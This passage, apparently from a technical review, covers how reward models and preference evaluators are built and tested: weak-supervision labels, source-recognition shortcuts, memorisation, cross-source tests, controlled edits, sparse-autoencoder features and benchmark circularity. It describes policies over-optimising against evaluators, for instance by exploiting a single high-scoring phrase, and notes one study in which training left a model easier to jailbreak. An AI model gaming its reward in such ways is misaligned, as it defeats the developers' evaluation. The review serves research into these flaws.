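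The kind of damage also limits what the evaluator can learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, the evaluator may learn about format or refusals but not about subtle falsehoods.

### Weak supervision

In weak supervision, simple programs look at the text, and the developer combines their verdicts into a label. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, applied it to preference data in four steps:

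1. Write rules that compare two answers and either pick one or abstain. The researchers' rules favoured answers that were longer, harder to read, more positive in tone or less varied in vocabulary, and answers with more numbers or fewer offensive words.
2. Run the rules on a small labelled sample to measure how often each one gives a verdict and how often that verdict is right.
3. Fit a label model, which combines the rules' votes into a probability that one answer is preferred.
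4. Use the label model on unlabelled pairs, discard those with low confidence, and train an evaluator on the rest together with the original labels.

If the rules err independently and both answers are equally likely at the start, a rule with accuracy a adds log(a/(1 − a)) to the log-odds of the answer it picks. In MT-Bench, the rules for length, numbers and reading difficulty were right 70%, 64% and 60% of the time. If the first two pick answer B and the third picks A, the log-odds for B are 0.85 + 0.55 − 0.42 = 0.98, a probability of 73%. But longer answers tend to contain more numbers, so adding the length and numbers terms partly counts the same evidence twice.

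The rules predicted the human labels in Anthropic-HH poorly. The length rule matched them only 52% of the time, and the label model, which combined all the rules, matched them on 53% of the pairs it labelled. In one case, a user asked what year Nebraska joined the union, and the label model ranked "What year?" above the correct answer, "1867".

The table shows how well evaluators predicted held-out labels, measured by F1. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings.

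| Dataset | Original labels | F1 with original labels only | Best F1 with rule-based labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 14,472 | 59.5 | No gain |
| Anthropic-HH | 7,236 | 56.1 | No gain |
| Anthropic-HH | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Anthropic-HH | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,146 | 65.1 | Over 68 |
| MT-Bench | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

Rule-based labels helped most when there were few original labels, and did little or nothing for the larger sets. The reported gains are biased upward because the last column gives the best of several runs on the same test data. The MT-Bench test set has only 386 examples, so each score on it has a sampling error of about 2 points. The held-out labels may also favor longer outputs, as the rules do, which would inflate the gains.

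Some label models don't need a labelled sample. *SALUS* (2026), which looks for wrong answers in tests of database queries, estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree. Suppose three independent rules are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Pairs of them agree 62%, 56% and 54% of the time, and those rates are enough to calculate the three accuracies if each rule does better than chance. If the first two rules also share a length bias and agree 80% of the time, the same calculation overestimates their accuracies as 97% and 82%.

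Other recent work improves the rules themselves. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) generates rules automatically, and *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) repairs faulty ones with a few correct labels. *DC-W2S* (2026) uses stronger sources to train a process reward model for biology, labeling each reasoning step by a majority vote among AI judges and sampled continuations.

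### Recognising the model

Suppose that every preferred answer in a dataset comes from model L and every rejected one from model S. If L gives an answer y with probability p(y) and S gives it with probability q(y), the chance that L wrote a and S wrote b, rather than the reverse, is

p(a)q(b) / (p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r(y) = log(p(y)/q(y))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. With unlimited data, the evaluator's score therefore measures how much more likely L is than S to write a given answer. Quality affects the score only as far as it helps tell the two models apart.

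Suppose L is correct 80% of the time and S 60%, and L uses headings in 60% of its answers and S in 20%. If headings and correctness are unrelated within each model, correctness raises an answer's score by 0.98 and headings raise it by 1.79. A wrong answer with headings then scores 0.81 higher than a correct one without them.

*More is Less* (2025) reports safety training results that fit this account. When researchers paired a model's own answers with answers from people or other models, the training loss fell quickly, but the model was easier to jailbreak than one trained only on its own answers. The paper suggests that the mixed pairs let the model exploit superficial patterns. Performance on general tasks changed little, so ordinary benchmarks might not have revealed the problem.

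Recognising an output's source can be useful, as long as it isn't mistaken for the ability to judge quality. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) deliberately trains evaluators to tell policies apart and uses the measured differences as rewards. It reports better preference accuracy than larger standard reward models.

Held-out pairs from the same two models can't reveal this mistake. An evaluator that only recognises L, and does so 95% of the time, scores 95% on them. If people prefer L's answer in 80% of pairs, that evaluator agrees with people only 77% of the time (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05), less than the 80% it would get by always picking L.

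A developer can test whether an evaluator has learned to recognise which model wrote an answer, rather than judge its quality, by swapping the sources in part of the data so that the weaker model writes the better answer. For example, the developer can select questions with known answers that the weaker model got right and the stronger model got wrong. Reversing the labels without changing the answers doesn't work, because an evaluator that measures quality would fail too. Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in one experiment and the gains disappeared, but training then favoured both the weaker model and the worse answers, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

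The table shows what three hypothetical evaluators would score.

| Evaluator | L wrote the better answer | S wrote the better answer | L wrote both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises L and ignores quality | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Measures quality and ignores the source | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Does some of each | 95% | 40% | 78% |

In the last row, the log-odds of a correct choice are 2.94 when L wrote the better answer and −0.41 when S did. If the effects of quality and source add, quality contributes the average, 1.27, which corresponds to 78% correct choices when both answers come from the same source. This assumes that the differences in quality are equally large in all three columns. If S's better answers are only slightly better than L's, even an evaluator that ignores the source will do worse on the swapped pairs, so the developer also needs pairs from a single model.

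Swapped pairs can also weaken the shortcut during training. If S writes the preferred answer in 10% of training pairs, knowing only which model wrote each answer still gives log-odds of 2.20 in favour of L. At 30% this falls to 0.85, and at 50% to zero. But someone has to find pairs in which S wrote the better answer, and an AI judge may favour answers from a model related to it. An easier option is to have each model answer under both a good and a bad instruction, then pair L's good answers with S's bad ones and S's good answers with L's bad ones equally often. Recognising the model then doesn't help the evaluator predict the label, though it may still learn to recognise the instruction.

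## Testing what an evaluator has learned to measure

An evaluator that has learned to favour length, or to recognise which model wrote an answer, can still do well on held-out labels from the same source. A random split puts labels from the same kinds of raters, on answers from the same models, in both the training and held-out sets.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such shortcuts in PRISM and Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter evaluator on overlapping subsets, so that each pair of answers was in the training data for 20 copies and held out for the other 5. If the copies trained on a pair give its chosen answer an average probability of 0.9, and the other copies give it 0.4, the pair's memorisation score is 0.5.

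In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, which model wrote an answer was one of the strongest predictors of how the evaluators behaved. They favoured the models that raters favoured on average, and did much worse on unseen pairs in which the less popular model had won. One model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, but the evaluators did poorly there on unseen pairs from less educated raters, nearly all of whom came from a second wave of recruitment. These raters' English and topics were similar to other people's, so the researchers suspect that the evaluators memorised something specific to that wave.

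The evaluators also tended to prefer longer answers and answers that complied with the request when tested on unseen pairs. They had to memorise many of the exceptions, such as a pair in which a one-word answer was labelled the better one.

Pairs with a strong human preference were among the most memorised, although they should be the easiest to generalise from. In PRISM, this may be partly a product of the method, because the training loss depended on the strength of the preference. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not depend on it.

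Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing an evaluator on whole groups of users, or on models, that are absent from its training data. Comparing its scores with labels from other sources tests it more broadly.

### Testing on labels from other sources

In a cross-source test, a developer trains an evaluator on one source of labels and tests it on several. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses a strict form of this test, in which no examples from the other domains contribute to training, labelling or tuning. A developer who chooses the version of the evaluator that does best on the other sources has used those sources for tuning, and needs another source for the final test.

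The figures in this table are invented.

| Source of test labels | Evaluator trained on user votes | Evaluator trained on expert choices |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 84% | 63% |
| Crowd workers | 72% | 66% |
| AI judge | 75% | 69% |
| Experts | 54% | 73% |

The evaluator trained on votes predicts other votes well but does little better than guessing on expert choices, at 54%. The experts' labels are not mostly noise, because the other evaluator predicts them with 73% accuracy. Averaging the table's results over sources can be misleading, since the vote-trained evaluator has the higher average, 71% against 68%, even though it is much worse for a developer who wants expert judgement.

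Real evaluators also tend to do best on data from the source they were trained on. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained evaluators on each of three preference datasets and tested them on all three. In most cases, the evaluator trained on a dataset did best on it. The difference can be large when the labels record different qualities, as with Siththaranjan and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness evaluators.

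A related test keeps the answers the same and changes what the user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) generated four answers in different styles to each prompt, then rewrote the prompt so that only one answer was appropriate, and paraphrased each new prompt twice. An evaluator that always prefers one style can't do well on this test, however popular that style is. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

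The main weakness of cross-source tests is that a new source of labels usually comes with new prompts and answers. For example, *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tests evaluators of answers about images on three datasets. One has preferences from an AI judge, one has false details deliberately added to good answers, and one has human corrections. The datasets also take their instructions from different places, so the labels may not be the only cause of a drop in accuracy between them. Having every source label the same outputs would solve this problem.

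Poor transfer can also come from gaps in the training data rather than bad labels. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained evaluators on four datasets and tested them on the same set of answers. Accuracy depended partly on how well the training comparisons covered the kinds of comparison in the test. The test labels came from a Skywork reward model, so the experiment measured agreement with that model, not with people.

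### Changing one feature at a time

Cross-source tests can reveal that an evaluator has learned something peculiar to its labels, but not what it is. If a developer suspects a particular feature, such as list formatting, a controlled edit can test for it:

1. Have a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature while keeping the content.
2. Have it rewrite the result without the feature, so that both versions carry traces of rewriting.
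3. Score both versions with the evaluator.
4. Ask people which version they prefer.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* followed this procedure for length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, with human votes on 100 pairs per feature. The four reward models it tested disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it no more often than people did.

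The rate of disagreement depends on how often people and reward models each choose the edited version. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists. But if both preferred the list 89.5% of the time, the rate the paper gives for models, they would disagree on only 19% of pairs even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. The 15% rate is therefore weak evidence that the models can detect when a list is useful.

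The paper's formula may also overstate the disagreement. People could declare a tie, but the formula counts any pair without a human majority for the edited version as a preference for the original. An evaluator that slightly favours the edited version in a tied pair is therefore counted as wrong.

The hardest part is changing only one feature of an answer. In the paper's example for length, the short answer is that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds that the exercise might be jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, so someone may prefer it for the extra detail rather than the length.

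The researchers then retrained the reward models with added pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to include the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 points on jargon, but by only 3.4 points on length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery, because the models had not been overvaluing those features and the training made the models undervalue them. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer watching only that benchmark would have missed both the improvements and the harm.

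Edits can also test whether an evaluator notices changes that should matter. In *Style over Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed an important fact in each of a model's answers, and the model's score from an AI judge, GPT-4o mini, fell by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because sarcasm changes the whole answer, while a false fact may change one word, but few developers would want a judge to penalize sarcasm so much more than factual errors. Testing both relevant and irrelevant edits is important because an evaluator that ignored every change would pass any test made only of irrelevant ones.

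### Finding features nobody suspected

A developer can edit only features that someone has thought of. To find others, the developer can use feature analysis, which identifies describable traits of the answers that predict the labels or the evaluator's scores.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero for any one input. Ideally, each number responds to one recognisable trait. The method applies the autoencoder to the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair, and a language model then describes each trait from the pairs in which it is strongest.

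The method separates the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. For example, if both answers in every pair are polite, the labels can't show whether raters care about politeness. Across seven datasets, Movva and colleagues found that a few readable features accounted for most of the signal that ordinary preference models could predict.

Features can also come directly from text. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare each text with five others and propose features that set it apart. They removed near-duplicates and rare features, then repeatedly added the feature that most helped a language model predict the original texts. Preference models built on the resulting features did about as well as models built on features chosen by experts. However, this procedure chooses features that describe the texts well,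 and it could discard a rare feature that strongly affects the labels.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the evaluator itself. The score is a weighted sum of the features,

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the answer and wᵢ is its learned weight. A developer can see which features raised a score and change a weight that looks wrong.

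One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations. These sound like topics as much as qualities. If both answers to a coding question contain code, the feature adds about the same amount to each score, so it does little to decide between them. *SparseRM* (2025) shows a similar mixture. In its analysis of a truthfulness dataset, four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether statements were correct, while others responded to things such as joking or concluding remarks.

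A readable description is only a hypothesis about what a feature does. A feature called "detailed explanation" might respond to length, and when two features usually occur together, the analysis can divide their effect between them misleadingly. The list of features may also be incomplete. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their 84 annotated features, together with the datasets' own information about raters and answers, explained 52% of the variation in how well evaluators did on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment. They warn that these are associations, not causes. A developer can use feature analysis to identify a feature that may be influencing an evaluator, then test that influence with a controlled edit.

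### Optimising against the evaluator

An optimisation test shows what happens when a policy is optimised for high scores, which the other tests do not. The developer trains a policy against the evaluator, or picks the highest-scoring of n answers for increasing n, and has an independent judge rate the results at each stage. Over-optimisation begins where the judge's ratings start to fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set out the standard version of this test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the true judge, had it label comparisons, and trained smaller evaluators on those labels. When they picked the best of n answers, the true score approximately followed

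true score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for the evaluator and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the starting model's usual ones. For the best of n answers, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With policy training, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
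|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

A developer who stopped at 64 answers would see steady improvement and miss the later decline. The test therefore has to apply at least as much optimization pressure as the evaluator will face in use.

Later experiments show how much an evaluator's training labels and form can matter. Ye and Benton's policies quickly over-optimised the scores-only evaluator but not the one that learned from written feedback. The weakness of Fang and colleagues' majority-label evaluator appeared in policy training but not in picking the best of several answers.

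These tests are only as reliable as the independent judge. In Gao's design, the true judge also supplies the training labels, so by definition the labels contain no systematic error. The test shows how a smaller evaluator's mistakes grow as a policy is optimized against it, but not what happens when the labels are biased towards length or flattery. If the judge overrated long answers, a policy that learned to write them would appear to improve throughout. People who had no part in the labelling are a better check, provided they have enough time to verify the answers.

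Training a policy on a crude reward, such as length alone, also provides a useful comparison. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several studies in which simple measures of surface features worked almost as well as reward models. If a length reward gives nearly the same improvement as the evaluator, either the evaluator has learned little more than length or the final judge can't detect the difference.

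### What a benchmark rank can predict

Optimisation tests are expensive, so developers often choose an evaluator by its rank on a benchmark of fixed comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found weak or even inverse correlations between RewardBench scores and results in use. It also reports tests of 31 open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. Scores were positively correlated overall, but a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably bring improvement elsewhere.

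The table averages their published scores on six benchmarks other than RewardBench.

| Evaluator | RewardBench | Average of six others |
|---|---|---|
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 67.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, older version | 94.3 | 67.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 93.7 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.2 | 68.6 |

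The smallest model scores almost ten points below the first on RewardBench but slightly above it on the other six benchmarks. Skywork ran this comparison and makes three of the five models, but the older Skywork model shows the same weakness as its competitor. The researchers also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores are not independent successes.

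The other six benchmarks also consist of fixed answers, which limits what they can predict. If one answer in 1,000 contained a phrase that gets a very high score regardless of quality, RewardBench's 2,985 pairs would include about six such answers, too few to affect the ranking. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers would select an answer with the phrase about 1.6% of the time, but picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 would do so 63% of the time. A policy in training could learn to use the phrase in every answer.

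Benchmarks that count correct choices also ignore the size of the score gaps, which matters in policy training.

### Benchmarks labelled by AI judges

Experts are slow and expensive judges of long reports, so some benchmarks take their answers from AI judges. An evaluator can then score well by sharing the judge's errors. Such benchmarks can also agree with one another without measuring correctness. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight language models and found that Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, correlated at 0.81 with human votes in Chatbot Arena but only at 0.40 and 0.51 with two benchmarks that use known answers. With only eight models, neither of the lower correlations is clearly different from zero.

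*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by testing how well evaluators rank research reports. The benchmark has 331 groups of two to four reports on the same question. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports against detailed rubrics, and the researchers kept groups whose reports had similar lengths and fairly close scores. Prompted language models did much better than ordinary reward models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 78.9%, while the best reward model that produces a numerical score reached 63.8%.

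The researchers defend their benchmark against the charge of circularity by noting that neither main judge was among the 19 evaluators they tested, that people checked the labels, and that reward models unrelated to the judges ranked in a consistent order across the benchmark's parts. They acknowledge that GPT-4.1, one of the evaluators they tested, had helped to score some reports at an early stage.

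The overlap is wider if we include related models. Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to the same family as one of the main judges. Kimi K2 Thinking helped to filter the data, and the researchers tested Kimi K2 Instruct. GPT-4.1 (91.9%), Kimi K2 Instruct (87.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (81.9%) scored highest on pairs of reports, and all three have some connection to the labels. But a Qwen model with no such connection scored less than a point below Gemini on pairs, and GPT-4.1 fell to 60.1% at picking the best of three reports. The results are compatible with some favouritism towards connected models, but they don't establish it.

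The human check is the strongest part of the defence, though it has limits. Three annotators, each with a PhD or studying for one, ranked the reports independently. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved. The researchers also discarded groups on which the annotators completely disagreed with the AI judge. This removed bad labels, but also the cases most likely to expose an evaluator that shares the judge's mistakes. Keeping those reports and correcting their labels would make the test harder.

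The annotators also worked from the same rubrics as the AI judges, so their agreement can't show that the rubrics measure what makes a report good. This matters because the evaluators didn't see the rubrics. In a manual review of 52 wrong verdicts, the researchers attributed 63.5% to evaluators judging by criteria outside the rubric. In one case, the reports compared reinforcement learning with distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. A third of the rubric's points were for explaining why distillation works better. Three evaluators instead preferred the report with more recent sources and concrete results. The benchmark counts this as an error, but a reader might reasonably make the same choice.

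Two evaluators made a clearer error when they dismissed a report's box-office figure for the Chinese film *Nezha 2* as invented. They didn't know about the film's record, and they had misread the Chinese unit for 100 million as a billion. The researchers could separate mistakes like this from differences in standards by asking experts to rank some of the reports without the rubric and checking which evaluators agree with the experts.
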